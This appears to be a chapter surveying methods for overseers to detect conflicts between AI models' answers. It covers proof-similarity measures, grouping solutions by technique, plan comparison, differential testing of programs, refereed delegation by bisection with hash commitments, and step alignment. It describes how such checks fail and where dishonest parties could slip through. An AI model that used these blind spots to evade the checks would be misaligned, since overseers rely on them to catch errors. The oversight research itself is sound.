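The semantic measures treat a proof as a procedure that takes a finite set of primes and finds a prime outside it. For the set {2, 3, 5, 7}, Euclid's proof gives 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 + 1, or 211, which is prime. Goldbach's proof tries 3, 5 and 17, and gives 17. Furstenberg's proof, which looks nothing like Euclid's, also gives 211. Nikolaou tested all 1,024 subsets of the first ten primes, and Furstenberg's proof gave the same prime as Euclid's every time.

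That agreement depends on how Nikolaou turns one step of Furstenberg's proof into a procedure. The step uses the fact that a non-empty open set contains arbitrarily large numbers, without specifying which number to take. Nikolaou's procedure takes the first suitable one, which he considers the natural choice. When he took the second instead, the answer for {2, 3} changed from 7 to 13, and the similarity to Euclid's proof fell from 1 to 0.

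### The same comparison in Lean

Nikolaou repeated the comparison in Lean with 19 proofs of three results: the infinitude of primes, the irrationality of the square root of 2, and the formula for the sum of the first n whole numbers. Software extracted 18 measures, and dependency measures again did best. Overlap in dependencies averaged 1.00 for pairs of proofs labelled the same, 0.66 for similar pairs and 0.45 for dissimilar pairs.

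The order holds for these averages, but not for every proof. On the primes theorem, Furstenberg's proof scored 0.70, while a proof that cites Mathlib's version of Euclid's argument scored only 0.66. This second proof looks different because its argument is inside a library result. AI-written proofs often cite known results too, so a measure could easily overstate how new they are.

Lean's own rule for when two proofs are equal is no help here, because its kernel treats all proofs of the same statement as equal, a principle called *proof irrelevance*. This is sensible for a proof checker, because later theorems depend only on whether the statement has a proof. Nikolaou used the kernel to compare 70 pairs of proofs, each pair proving the same theorem, and every pair came out equal. Comparing normal forms in Lean had the opposite problem, as even the rearranged version of Euclid's proof had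 a different normal form from the original.

Proofs that look different can also depend on the same result. One of the 19 proofs deduces that there are infinitely many primes from the fact that the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/5 + 1/7 + … grows without limit. Nikolaou traced its dependencies and found that Mathlib's proof that the sum grows without limit relies, several steps back, on Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes. The proof is valid, but it isn't independent of Euclid's. If two models' prose proofs both relied on the same unchecked lemma, an error in that lemma could undermine both, and comparing the proofs would show no conflict.

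All the proofs in these experiments were valid, so the results don't show how well any measure detects errors. Nikolaou points out that changing one symbol can make a valid proof invalid, so the distance between two proofs can be very small even when one is right and the other wrong. He suggests comparing an AI-written prose proof with the closest known proof and focusing the checks on steps that have no counterpart there. This could help an overseer decide where to look first, but it would not reliably catch a small mistake in a familiar-looking step.

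### Grouping prose proofs by technique

Most of Nikolaou's measures need a formal proof or a list of the results it cites. The main exception, which compresses the prose versions, barely separated the arguments (0.31, 0.30 and 0.27 in the table). Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, instead used a language model to group written solutions by technique. They asked 13 models to solve competition problems and sampled four solutions per problem from each model. To measure variety, they used 119 problems that people had solved in at least three different ways. The method has four steps:

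1. Remove solutions with a wrong final answer or an incomplete justification.
2. Have an LLM summarise the main techniques in each remaining solution.
3. Give all the summaries for a problem to the LLM at once, and have it group those that use similar techniques.
4. Calculate the entropy of each model's solutions over the groups.

This is the same calculation as semantic entropy, but over techniques instead of meanings, so a model that always uses the same technique scores 0.

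The LLM grouped solutions more consistently when it read summaries than when it read full texts. Petrov and colleagues had it group all the solutions to a problem, then group a smaller selection of them, and checked whether each pair stayed together or apart. The two groupings agreed on 88.6% of pairs with summaries and 79.4% with full texts. Even with summaries, about one pair in nine changed depending on which other solutions the LLM saw. This test measures consistency, not correctness, because mathematicians can reasonably disagree about what counts as the same approach.

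The models often repeated methods. On average, four attempts at a problem contained 1.78 distinct methods. When the prompt asked for several methods at once, the average rose to 2.39, but the number of correct solutions out of four fell from 2.20 to 1.73. The method counts seem to include incorrect solutions, because DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 2.26 methods but only 1.30 correct solutions. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most accurate model, was also the most repetitive, with 1.42 methods per problem. When asked for several methods, it averaged 3.05 with only a small loss of accuracy. An overseer who wants a different argument should therefore ask for one, since another run will often produce the same argument.

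A second source of solutions can add variety too. Petrov and colleagues found that 24% of the models' correct solutions used a technique missing from their collection of human solutions, and 31% of the human solutions used a technique that no model used. In geometry, for example, models often calculated with coordinates, trigonometry or complex numbers. The human collection was incomplete, so the techniques missing from it aren't necessarily new.

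Grouping solutions by technique can't replace checking whether they are valid. In a sample of 200 solutions, the filter that removes bad solutions made 13 mistakes, and in 10 of them it accepted a solution that left out an important step. The LLM that groups the solutions is also prompted to ignore minor differences in calculation, so two solutions that use the same technique but calculate different values for the same quantity could end up in one group, even though they conflict. To find that conflict, a detector has to compare the steps.

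## When two plans or programs conflict

A claim is true or false, but a plan is something to carry out, so two plans can differ completely without either being wrong. Suppose one report tells an engineer to reach the dam by the coast road and another recommends the hill road. No single trip follows both, so the earlier test for conflicting advice would flag them, although both roads lead to the dam and nobody has made a mistake. For plans, it helps to separate four situations:

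| How the plans differ | Example | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| They are alternative routes to one goal | Lower the reservoir through the gates, or through a pipe at the base | Cost and convenience |
| Nobody can carry out both | Close the access road for repairs in March, or use it in March to bring in pumps | A new timetable, or a choice |
| They serve different goals | Store water for the fields, or make room for a flood | A decision by the town |
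| They rest on contradictory predictions | The snow on the hills will melt in April, or in June | Evidence about the snow |

One pair of plans can belong in several rows.

### Why the dam reports give opposite advice

Report A advises the town to keep the reservoir full until May, while Report B advises lowering it in March. The town can't do both, so the pair belongs in the second row, but an overseer also needs to know why the models' recommendations differ.

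The two plans may disagree about one fact, the spillway's capacity. At 400 cubic metres a second, the spillway could carry a flood like that of 1974 with the reservoir full, but at 250 the reservoir would need spare room. An engineer could measure the spillway to settle which figure is right and whether the reservoir needs that room.

But the models might recommend different plans even when they use the same figures. Suppose both use the costs in the earlier example (1 million to lower the reservoir, 20 million if the dam fails) and a 4% chance of failure. Lowering the reservoir becomes worthwhile at 5%, so a model that minimises the average loss would keep it full. A model that limits the risk of failure to 1% would lower it. Measuring the spillway again wouldn't resolve this conflict, because it is about values.

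Swapping the disputed figure can again show which explanation is right. If Report A's model recommends lowering the reservoir when given the figure of 250, the spillway figure probably caused the disagreement. If its recommendation stays the same, the overseer should ask how much risk each model considers acceptable.

*Planning with Partial Preference Models* (2011) gives an example in which preferences alone change the best plan. It scores seven plans by time and cost, with lower scores being better:

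V = w × time + (1 − w) × cost

The weight w, between 0 and 1, represents how much the user cares about time. The fastest plan takes 4 units of time and costs 25, the cheapest takes 12 and costs 5, and a middle plan takes 7 and costs 15. By this formula, the cheapest plan is best when w is below about 0.67, the fastest is best above 0.77, and the middle one is best between those values. Two models could therefore agree on every time and cost but recommend different plans. Another of the seven plans takes 8 and costs 20, so it is both slower and more expensive than the middle plan. If a model recommended it, no weighting of time and cost would explain the choice, so the overseer should look for a mistaken figure or an unstated goal.

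### Comparing plans by their effects

Automated planning is the branch of computer science in which programs work out sequences of actions. Its definitions make it possible to compare plans by what they do. In *From Stories to Cities to Games* (2026), a planning problem includes a set of possible states, a set of actions, an initial state, a goal and a *transition function* γ. The function gives the state s′ that results from taking action a in state s:

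γ(s, a) = s′

A plan is a list of actions that leads from the initial state to one that satisfies the goal. An action can have *preconditions*, which must hold before it can be taken, and *effects*, which are the changes it makes.

For example, suppose that the crack in the dam's east wall is just below the waterline, and that the goal is to seal it. Three actions are available:

| Action | Precondition | Effects |
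|---|---|---|
| Open the gates | None | The water falls below the crack, and the river floods the road downstream |
| Seal the crack from a platform | The water is below the crack | The crack is sealed |
| Seal the crack with divers | The gates are shut | The crack is sealed |

Plan 1 is to open the gates and then work from a platform. Plan 2 is to send divers. Simulating both from the same starting state, with the reservoir full and the gates shut, gives these outcomes:

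| | Start | After Plan 1 | After Plan 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crack | Open | Sealed | Sealed |
| Reservoir | Full | Low | Full |
| Road downstream | Dry | Flooded | Dry |

Both plans have the same goal, but Plan 1 has two side effects that could matter more to the town than the choice of repair method. Simulation also reveals plans that fail. For example, if the workers did the two steps of Plan 1 in reverse order, they would end up on a platform with the crack still under water.

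A detector has to check more than one order of carrying out two plans to find out whether they exclude each other. Opening the gates first rules out sending the divers, but the gates can still be opened if the divers go first.

Using one simulator for both plans can hide a disagreement about what the actions do. Suppose Plan 1's author expects the water to fall below the crack in ten days, and Plan 2's author expects it to take two months. The overseer should simulate each plan under both predictions. If Plan 1 meets the town's deadline only under its own author's prediction, the plans depend on contradictory predictions. Reports in ordinary prose seldom list each action's preconditions and effects, so a model or an expert usually has to supply them and may get them wrong.

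### What measures of plan distance count

Planning researchers have devised many measures of how different two plans are, mostly to help programs offer users a variety of plans. The simplest divides the number of actions that two plans share by the number that appear in either. *Bridging the Gap between Structural and Semantic Similarity in Diverse Planning* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and colleagues, 2023) compared this with other measures on two 15-step plans for moving crates, which were identical except that one used truck 0 and the other used truck 1. A score of 1 means no measured difference.

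| What the measure compares | Score | Does it track outcomes? |
|---|---|---|
| When and in what order the plans achieve each part of the goal | 1.00 | Yes, but not side effects |
| The states that the plans pass through | 0.79 | Yes, including side effects |
| Shared actions | 0.25 | No |
| Shared groups of dependent actions | 0.14 | No |
| Whether one plan contains every action in the other | 0.00 | No |

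Both plans deliver every crate to the same place, but their score for shared actions is low. They share only 6 of 24 distinct actions because nine steps in each plan name the truck. Abdelwahed, Espasa and colleagues also compared two plans with the same 15 actions in a different order. These plans were identical by the shared-action measure but not by the measure based on parts of the goal, because the crates reached their final positions in a different order. An overseer would care about that difference only if somebody needed one crate sooner.

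Even plans with no actions in common can pass through similar states. In an example from *Planning with Partial Preference Models*, the distance between two such plans is 1, the maximum, when measured by actions, but only 0.5 when measured by states, assuming the shorter plan stays at the goal once it arrives. Bryce, in *Landmark-Based Plan Distance Measures for Diverse Planning*, warns that counting structural differences can mislead because plans that look different can mean the same thing. *Evaluating Diversity in Classical Planning* found that two existing measures failed to identify plans with unnecessary actions.

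In *Diverse Planning with Simulators via Linear Temporal Logic*, Abdelwahed, Toniolo and colleagues (2025) let the user decide which features make two plans different. Their program uses a simulator and treats two plans as the same if they match on every chosen feature, such as total cost and the order in which they achieve parts of the goal. This suits an overseer who knows which features matter, but the program ignores differences in any feature the user leaves out, such as whether a plan floods the road below a dam.

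None of these measures detects conflict by itself. Two good plans for the same goal can differ greatly, and reversing two steps can make a workable plan fail.

### Programs and differential testing

Programs are the clearest case because a computer can run them, so nobody has to guess their effects. Two programs are *functionally equivalent* if they give the same output for every possible input, however different their code looks. Programs with similar code can also behave differently. *Code-MUE* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one program that finds the largest number in a list and another that finds the smallest. Their code is almost identical, and an embedding model places them close together, but changing ">" to "<" reverses what the program does.

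*Differential testing* runs two or more programs on the same inputs and looks for different outputs. Suppose the town asks two models for a program that finds the highest water level in a list of readings, in metres above or below a mark on the dam. Program 1 starts with 0 as the highest level and updates it whenever a reading is higher. Program 2 sorts the readings and returns the last.

| Readings | Program 1 | Program 2 |
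|---|---|---|
| 3, 9, 4 | 9 | 9 |
| 7 | 7 | 7 |
| −5, −2 | 0 | −2 |

The third input proves that the programs differ, and here it also shows which one is wrong, because 0 isn't among the readings. In general, a difference shows only that at least one program is wrong, and only if the task allows that input and has a single correct output for it. A task that asks for any route between two towns may have several correct outputs. If the mark were at the bottom of the reservoir, no reading would be negative, so the difference would never matter. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025), which groups competition programs by their outputs, has a model write several programs that check whether an input is allowed, and keeps the input only if at least 75% of them accept it.

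A model can help find an input that separates two programs. *BACE* (2026) shows a model two programs along with the tests that both pass, and asks it to write a script that generates inputs on which they might differ. Running the programs on those inputs then shows whether their outputs differ, whereas a model that only reads the code can misjudge them. *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (2026) examined cases in which o4-mini's verdict differed from a benchmark's label. In 11 of them, the model relied on a surface similarity and wrongly called the programs equivalent. In another 17, the label was wrong, and in four of those the model had identified an input that made the programs behave differently.

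He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling*, use differential testing to choose among programs written by one model:

1. The model writes 18 programs for the same task.
2. A *fuzzer*, a tool that keeps altering inputs to reach new parts of a program's code, generates test inputs from one of them.
3. All 18 programs run on those inputs. The distance between two programs is the share of inputs on which their results differ.
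4. The method sorts the programs into two clusters and picks the most central program in the larger one.

This raised GPT-4.1-mini's share of correct programs on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, from 59.8% to 65.5%, and GPT-5-nano's from 82.5% to 87.1%. Choosing the program usually takes no further model calls. However, inputs generated from one program may miss a special case that only another program handles differently.

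The method also assumes that the larger cluster is more likely to be right, but a model can repeat the same mistake. Ren and colleagues asked a small coding model 100 times for a program that lists the even digits between two numbers. The programs behaved almost identically, with an uncertainty score of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, but all of them were wrong because they listed even numbers such as 10 and 12, which are not digits.

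### Why passing every test is not proof

Two programs can match on every test and still differ on an input that nobody tried. Ravuri and Amarasinghe (2025), in *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering*, give the chance of missing a difference. If two programs differ on a share δ of inputs, then m random tests will all miss it with probability

(1 − δ)^m

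If two programs differ on 1% of inputs, 100 random tests will miss the difference 37% of the time, and 500 will miss it less than 1% of the time. But if they differ on only one input in a million, 500 tests will almost certainly miss it, and that input might be the one that matters. Ren and colleagues therefore devote about half of their 20 test inputs to boundary cases, such as 0, −1 and empty lists. More computing power can't remove the problem entirely, because no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent. A proof can still settle particular pairs.

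Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, measured how much disagreement reveals about errors. Two programs can give different outputs only if at least one is wrong, so

chance of different outputs ≤ 2 × chance of a wrong output

If two programs sampled from a model differ 30% of the time, for example, the model's programs must be wrong at least 15% of the time. Valentin and colleagues had 16 models write ten programs for each task in two sets of short Python problems, MBPP and HumanEval. Disagreement revealed 69% of the tasks with errors on MBPP and 66% on HumanEval. Where the programs showed no disagreement, their outputs were still wrong 19% of the time on MBPP and 5% on HumanEval.

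An overseer with only two programs will miss more faults than one with several. When Valentin and colleagues used two GPT-4o programs instead of ten, the share of faulty tasks they detected fell from 72% to 40% on MBPP and from 70% to 33% on HumanEval.

### A medical rule for incompatible answers

A doctor can't compare two treatments by testing each separately on the same patient, as a programmer can with two programs. Researchers who compare medical answers therefore have to decide beforehand which differences count. In *Calibrated?*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) studied whether mentioning a patient's sexual orientation or religion changes a model's answers and its confidence in them. For questions without multiple-choice options, they had GPT-5-mini cluster sampled answers before calculating semantic entropy.

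Their prompt groups two answers if they give the same diagnosis, mechanism, drug, class of drug or management plan. It separates answers that give different diagnoses, mechanisms or classes of drug, and those that recommend "clearly incompatible plans". This is more useful for medicine than a general test of meaning, because it ignores extra explanation and focuses on what a doctor would do. But drug class is only a rough guide to conflict. The rule separates drugs from different classes even when both may be acceptable alternatives, and it groups drugs from the same class even if the patient has had a bad reaction to one of them.

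*A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) calculates entropy twice, first treating every differently worded diagnosis as separate and then grouping diagnoses by clinical category. A broad category could hide a difference that changes the treatment, so keeping both figures makes sense.

Testoni and Calixto inspected 50 clusters by hand to check that the answers within each were similar. This could reveal answers that GPT-5-mini had wrongly grouped together, but not matching answers that it had put in different clusters. They did not validate the clusters on a large scale, explaining that their case study was exploratory and that several groupings can be reasonable. A clinician reviewed 82 answers for correctness, not clustering, and agreed with GPT-5-mini on 89% of them (a kappa of 0.78). GPT-5-mini judged one answer from each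 cluster and the researchers applied its verdict to the rest, so two incompatible treatments in the same cluster would receive the same mark.

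## Finding the first differing step by repeated halving

Differential testing can show that two programs disagree, but not at which step. If two parties run the same program on the same input and report different results, a referee can find the first step where their computations differ. Computer scientists call this method *refereed delegation of computation*. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) presents a version for a client who rents computing power from several companies and lacks the resources to rerun the work. The client gets the right result if at least one company is honest.

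The referee looks for the *first divergent step*, the earliest step at which the two parties disagree. In a computation, a *state* is everything in the computer's memory at a given moment, and each step turns one state into the next.

### A dispute over 1,024 steps

Suppose the town hires two firms to run the same flood model, which calculates the state of the reservoir hour by hour for 1,024 hours. Both firms start from the same measurements, but they report different final water levels. The town clerk has time to calculate only one of those hours.

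The clerk asks both firms for their state after hour 512. If the states match, the clerk keeps the second half of the run, and otherwise the first half. Either way, the remaining stretch starts in agreement and ends in disagreement. If the states match up to hour 700 and differ from hour 701 onwards, the search goes like this:

| Round | Hour compared | States | Stretch that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
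| 1 | 512 | Match | 512–1,024 |
| 2 | 768 | Differ | 512–768 |
| 3 | 640 | Match | 640–768 |
| 4 | 704 | Differ | 640–704 |
| 5 | 672 | Match | 672–704 |
| 6 | 688 | Match | 688–704 |
| 7 | 696 | Match | 696–704 |
| 8 | 700 | Match | 700–704 |
| 9 | 702 | Differ | 700–702 |
| 10 | 701 | Differ | 700–701 |

The clerk then calculates one hour forward from the agreed state at hour 700 and compares the result with each firm's state at hour 701. At least one firm must be wrong, because the model allows only one correct result.

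*VerSum* (van den Hooff, Kaashoek and Zeldovich) explains that a first differing step always exists because the parties agree on the starting state and disagree on the outcome. The number of rounds grows slowly with the number of steps, from 20 for a million to 30 for a billion. *BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to save rounds by dividing the stretch into more than two parts. With 32 parts, the clerk would need only two rounds, but would have to compare 31 intermediate states in each.

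### Why neither side can change its story

A state can take up many gigabytes, so the parties send a *hash* of it instead, a short string calculated from the data. The same data always gives the same hash. The hash function must also be *collision-resistant*, which means that nobody can feasibly find two different pieces of data with the same hash. Kong, Peikert and colleagues (2019), in *Outsourcing Computation*, define this as a limit on an attacker's chance of success:

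chance of finding a collision ≤ t² / 2ⁿ

Here t is the attacker's computing time and n is a security setting. If n is 256 and t is 2⁸⁰, or about a trillion trillion, the chance is at most 2⁻⁹⁶. A hash therefore works as a commitment. If the clerk later asks a firm for its state at hour 700, the firm has to produce data that match the hash it already sent.

If parties commit to states one at a time, a dishonest party could report the correct final result, then give false midpoints and lose on purpose, which would discredit the correct result. In *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments*, Nehab and Teixeira (2022) prevent this by making each party commit to its whole history before the questions begin. The party builds a *Merkle tree* by hashing each state, then hashing the hashes in pairs until one remains. For 1,024 states, the tree has ten levels of pairing, and changing any state changes the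 final hash.

The tree also makes sure that the search finds the *first* difference. Suppose one firm's figures went wrong at hour 200, came right again by hour 300, and went wrong once more at hour 701. Every comparison in the table would come out the same, and the clerk would never see the earlier error. In a Merkle tree, the referee compares hashes that cover the whole first half, so a difference anywhere in that half shows up. Lerner, Amela and colleagues (2024), in *BitVMX*, get the same effect with a chain:

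hᵢ = hash(hᵢ₋₁, output of step i)

Each hash depends on all the earlier steps, so two histories that have parted keep different hashes even if their states later become identical.

### The guarantee

If at least one party is honest, a referee with very little computing power can reach the right result without knowing beforehand who is honest. Every state in the honest party's history is correct, including the agreed state just before the disputed step. When the referee calculates that step, the result matches the honest party's next state and shows that the other party's is wrong. The first divergent step is therefore also the other party's *first erroneous step*, the earliest step in its history that is wrong.

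The guarantee fails if every party is dishonest. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) points out that the procedure would still expose all but one of them, but the referee would accept a wrong result. *Specular* (2022) explains that the client accepts a unanimous answer immediately, so if all the parties report the same wrong result, nothing gets checked.

### What disputes cost

Much of the recent work on refereed delegation concerns blockchains, which are public records maintained by many computers. Computing on a blockchain is expensive because every computer repeats the work, so parties do long computations elsewhere and use the blockchain only as a referee.

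Nehab and Teixeira tested their method on a program that calculates electricity bills for 100 households in 10.2 billion instructions. One honest party faced 300 dishonest ones. Hashing the state after every instruction would have been too slow, so the parties first hashed it every 16.8 million instructions and then at finer intervals within the disputed stretch. This hashing increased the running time from 109 to 250 seconds. Each match took about eight minutes, and the honest party won the tournament in 128 minutes on one 48-core machine.

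Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira (2024), in *Dave*, developed this into a procedure for disputes with very many false claims:

1. Each party posts a hash of its whole history, along with a deposit.
2. The referee sorts the competing claims into small groups and matches each claim against every other claim in its group.
3. In each match, the two sides take turns revealing lower levels of their trees until they reach the first state that differs.
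4. One side submits a short cryptographic proof of which state follows from the last agreed one. The claim that fails this check loses the match, as does a claim whose defender runs out of time.
5. A claim that repeatedly fails to win its group drops out, and the rounds continue until one claim remains.

A claim gets several chances because the referee can't distinguish between an honest party whose messages an attacker is blocking and a dishonest party that is stalling. Nehab and colleagues estimate that a match costs less than 1/20 of an ether, Ethereum's currency. Against a million false claims, they estimate that the honest side would spend about 7 ether over five weeks and put down a deposit of 3 ether, all of which it would get back, while the attacker would lose 3 million ether. Most of the five weeks is there to allow for blocked messages, and an overseer comparing two reports wouldn't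 need that extra time.

Companies now use such systems with real money. Arbitrum says BoLD has run on two of its blockchains since February 2025. Cartesi's *Goodbye 2025* reports that the tournament method went live in June 2025, with a bounty for anyone who could break it. It also reports that a test in October found a temporary bug, which the company fixed.

### When honest machines disagree

Arun and colleagues apply refereed delegation to neural networks. If two companies report different results from the same training run, the referee finds the training step where their results first differ, then the first operation within that step where they differ, such as multiplying two matrices. Checking that operation takes about a hundredth of the computation needed to run the model.

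Two honest companies can get different results because computers round after each addition, which makes the order of the additions matter. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004 from left to right gets 1.00, because rounding removes each small number. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.01. Different chips add in different orders, so Arun and colleagues wrote software that fixes the order. For a Llama model with a billion parameters, this increased running time by 58% and training time by 67% on one chip. On an older chip, the increases were 218% and 374%.

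This method can settle whether a company ran a model correctly, but not whether the model's answer is true. Two companies that run the same model correctly, with the same prompt and random numbers, will get the same text, including any mistakes in it.

### Does written reasoning meet the conditions?

Refereed delegation depends on five conditions. Written reasoning meets some of them in part, but seldom all five:

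| Condition | In a computation | In written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Each state has one correct successor | A valid argument can continue in many ways |
| The same start | Both parties get the same program and input | The question is the same, but sources and assumptions may differ |
| States that can be compared exactly | Two hashes match or they don't | "1958" and "in the year 1958" have different hashes |
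| Checkable steps | The referee can run any single step | Arithmetic is checkable, but "the crack is probably harmless" may need an expert |
| At least one honest party | The client assumes it | Both models may be mistaken |

A single sentence in a report also doesn't contain the complete state, because later steps may depend on anything the report said or assumed earlier. Formal proofs in Lean come closest to meeting the conditions, but Lean's kernel can check both proofs in full, so nobody needs to search for the disputed step.

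Some steps depend on facts that no calculation can supply. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) describes a researcher who has to choose the more accurate of two AI models when each true answer requires an expensive experiment. Two competing parties each report what they claim are the true answers. If their reports differ, the researcher checks one disputed answer and then relies on the party that got it right. Applied to the dam, this would mean measuring the spillway and then trusting the rest of whichever report gave the right figure, which is safe only if one of the reports is right throughout.

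Requiring at least one honest party is therefore a much stronger condition for written reasoning than it sounds. "Honest" here means that every step is correct, so a well-intentioned model that makes one mistake doesn't qualify.

Even for computations, *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2019) considers the assumption too strong when all the parties care only about money. Kong and colleagues replace it with payments. Both parties receive a modest fee if their results match. If the results differ, the referee finds the disputed step, and the winner gets a much larger fee while the loser gets nothing. If two parties agreed to submit the same made-up answer, each would gain by breaking the agreement and computing the real answer. But this works because either party can find the right answer by running the program, and payments can't produce a correct answer about the dam if neither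 model can work it out.

### Different routes, and routes that rejoin

Halving breaks down when two arguments take different valid routes. Suppose two reports calculate how much water the reservoir will hold after a storm, in millions of cubic metres. Both start from 500, but they make the adjustments in a different order:

| After step | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add inflow of 120: 620 | Subtract the town's supply of 20: 480 |
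| 2 | Subtract release of 80: 540 | Subtract evaporation of 10: 470 |
| 3 | Subtract evaporation of 10: 530 | Subtract release of 80: 390 |
| 4 | Subtract the town's supply of 20: 510 | Add inflow of 100: 490 |

Report B's mistake is in step 4, where it adds 100 instead of 120. The totals after step 2 differ, so the search moves to the first half. The totals after step 1 also differ, so the search ends at step 1, which is correct in both reports. A referee who insisted on Report A's order would reject Report B at step 1, even if the mistake were in Report A instead.

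Arguments that diverge and later agree again cause the opposite problem. One of the two earlier proofs that there are infinitely many primes contained a false lemma, but both reached the theorem. Suppose both proofs then used the theorem to derive further results, and those results contradicted each other. If both stated the theorem at their midpoint, halving would discard the first half, including the false lemma. Comparing hashes of the whole first half wouldn't help, because it would flag the first sentence that the two proofs worded differently.

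The first differing step can also come after the first error. If both reports start from the same wrong inflow figure and differ only later, comparing them will direct an expert to the later step.

### What a shared format can save

Many of these problems become smaller if both sides must write their reasoning in the same format. The histories that van den Hooff and colleagues use contain only two kinds of line, one for calling a function and one for the value it returns. In their example, H(x) = x + 1, G(x) = 2 × H(2x), and F(x) = G(x) + H(x). The history of F(5) has eight lines and ends with 28. Suppose a faulty server returns 12 for H(10) instead of 11. Its values for G(5) and F(5) will then be wrong too, but only because H(10) is wrong. A referee who finds the first differing line needs to calculate only 10 + 1 to tell which side is wrong.

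An overseer could similarly give two models the same ordered list of questions:

| Question | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| What was the peak flow of the 1974 flood? | 310 | 310 |
| How much can the spillway pass with its gates open? | 400 | 250 |
| Can the spillway carry a flood like that of 1974? | Yes | No |
| Should the town lower the reservoir in March? | No | Yes |

The two reservoir plans first differ on the spillway's capacity, and their later differences probably follow from it. Swapping the capacity figure between the plans would test this.

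A list this short doesn't need halving. Arun and colleagues also skip it for fewer than 100 recorded states, because sending all the hashes at once is more efficient. Halving would be worthwhile for a very long chain of reasoning in which an expert had to make each comparison.

The overseer should still collect both completed lists before asking either model about the differences, so that each model commits to its answers in advance. The exact guarantee no longer holds, because two differently worded answers may mean the same thing, and a model may fill in the list without having reasoned in that order. The list can also omit the question the models disagree on. If every answer matches except the final recommendation, the overseer should look for a missing question, such as how much flood risk the town will accept.

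## Finding where two written arguments part

Halving works when two arguments pass through the same states in the same order. An overseer who receives two finished arguments usually can't assume this, so a detector must match up their steps before searching for the earliest conflict. It also needs a precise definition of "the place where two arguments part," which can mean several things.

### Four points that are easy to confuse

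Suppose that a pump moves 30 cubic metres of water an hour, and that the town runs it for 2 hours 15 minutes a day for four days. Two models calculate how much water it moves:

| Solution A | Solution B |
|---|---|
| A1. The pump runs for 2 hours 15 minutes a day. | B1. Each day the pump is on for 2 hours and 15 minutes. |
| A2. Over four days, it runs for 9 hours. | B2. Four days is 98 hours, so the pump is off most of the time. |
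| A3. It moves 9 × 30 = 270 cubic metres. | B3. 15 minutes is 0.15 hours. |
| | B4. Over four days, the pump is on for 4 × 2.15 = 8.6 hours. |
| | B5. It moves 8.6 × 30 = 258 cubic metres. |

- **The first difference in wording** is between A1 and B1, which mean the same thing.
- **The first erroneous step** is B2, because four days is 96 hours. The mistake is harmless, since Solution B never uses the figure.
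- **The source of the error that shows later** is B3, because 15 minutes is 0.25 hours. Solution A never converts minutes into hours, so it has no step that conflicts with this one.
- **The first divergent step** is at A2 and B4, which give 9 hours and 8.6 hours for the same total.

Someone who corrected only B2 would still get 258. An expert who looked only at B4 would find the multiplication correct and would have to go back a step to find the mistake.

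Wording is the least informative of the four. Even at temperature 0, a model can write two different texts for the same prompt, because rounding can reverse the order of two almost equally likely words. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recipe that calls for "sugar, flour, and", where the next word is "eggs" with probability 0.500 or "butter" with probability 0.499. Once that word changes, everything after it may change too. The paper cites experiments in which final answers were often much more stable than the text around them.

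The first step where the two solutions diverge is a better place to start. If their statements about the same point cannot both be right, at least one solution contains a mistake at or before that step, so an expert can begin there and read backwards. As with halving, the comparison won't reveal an earlier mistake that both solutions share.

In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) define the first erroneous step as the earliest one that asserts something false about the problem, the relevant physics or mathematics, or the solution's own earlier reasoning. Trying an approach and abandoning it is not an error, but a false statement made along the way is. In one of their examples, step 2 has an object falling from a height of 2R when the problem gives R, and a separate mistake in step 7 determines the numerical answer. Step 2 is the first erroneous step, even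 though step 7 determines the answer. They chose not to label the step most responsible for the answer because that would require a second, less reliable judgement.

### Matching the steps

A detector can look for the first divergent step in four stages:

1. Divide each solution into steps, with one claim or calculation in each.
2. Match steps that address the same point, even if their results differ.
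3. Allow matches out of order, and allow one step to match several.
4. Among the matched steps that conflict, find the earliest.

The first stage is easiest if the overseer can ask for numbered steps from the start. Yeadon and colleagues did this, and asked for one logical operation per step. A model can split existing solutions into steps.

*Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) has a prompt that suits the second stage. It matches steps that carry out the same underlying calculation, "even with different numbers/words", so it would pair A2 with B4. It also distinguishes steps that work on a calculation from steps that only refer to its result. B5 uses the running time without calculating it, so a detector that ignored this distinction could report the same conflict twice.

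Some matching rules would hide the conflict. *MM-THEBench* (2026) compares a model's steps with those of a known correct solution, and counts a full match only if the model's step is factually correct or logically consistent. This is reasonable for grading, but a detector that kept only full matches would discard the pair A2 and B4 because B4 is wrong.

Matching by position is also risky. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) points out that step numbers are not comparable when solutions differ in length, so it matches steps by how far through the solution they come. In the pump example, this would pair A2 with B3 because each is halfway through, even though one gives the total running time and the other converts minutes into hours.

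*The Shape of Reasoning* (2025) compares steps using embeddings and Smith–Waterman, an algorithm that finds the best-matching stretch of two sequences. The algorithm can skip steps but not reorder them. In the earlier storm example, the inflow comes first in one report and last in the other. Matching steps by content, regardless of order, pairs the inflow of 120 in one report with the inflow of 100 in the other, which is where the mistake is, and shows that the other three adjustments agree. Running totals should be compared only where they include the same adjustments.

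Merged steps are also common, and the matching prompt in *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025) allows one step to correspond to several. A2 covers both B3 and B4, because adding up four lots of 15 minutes implicitly converts them into an hour. If the detector matches A2 with B3 and B4 together, the expert sees the faulty conversion as well as the total.

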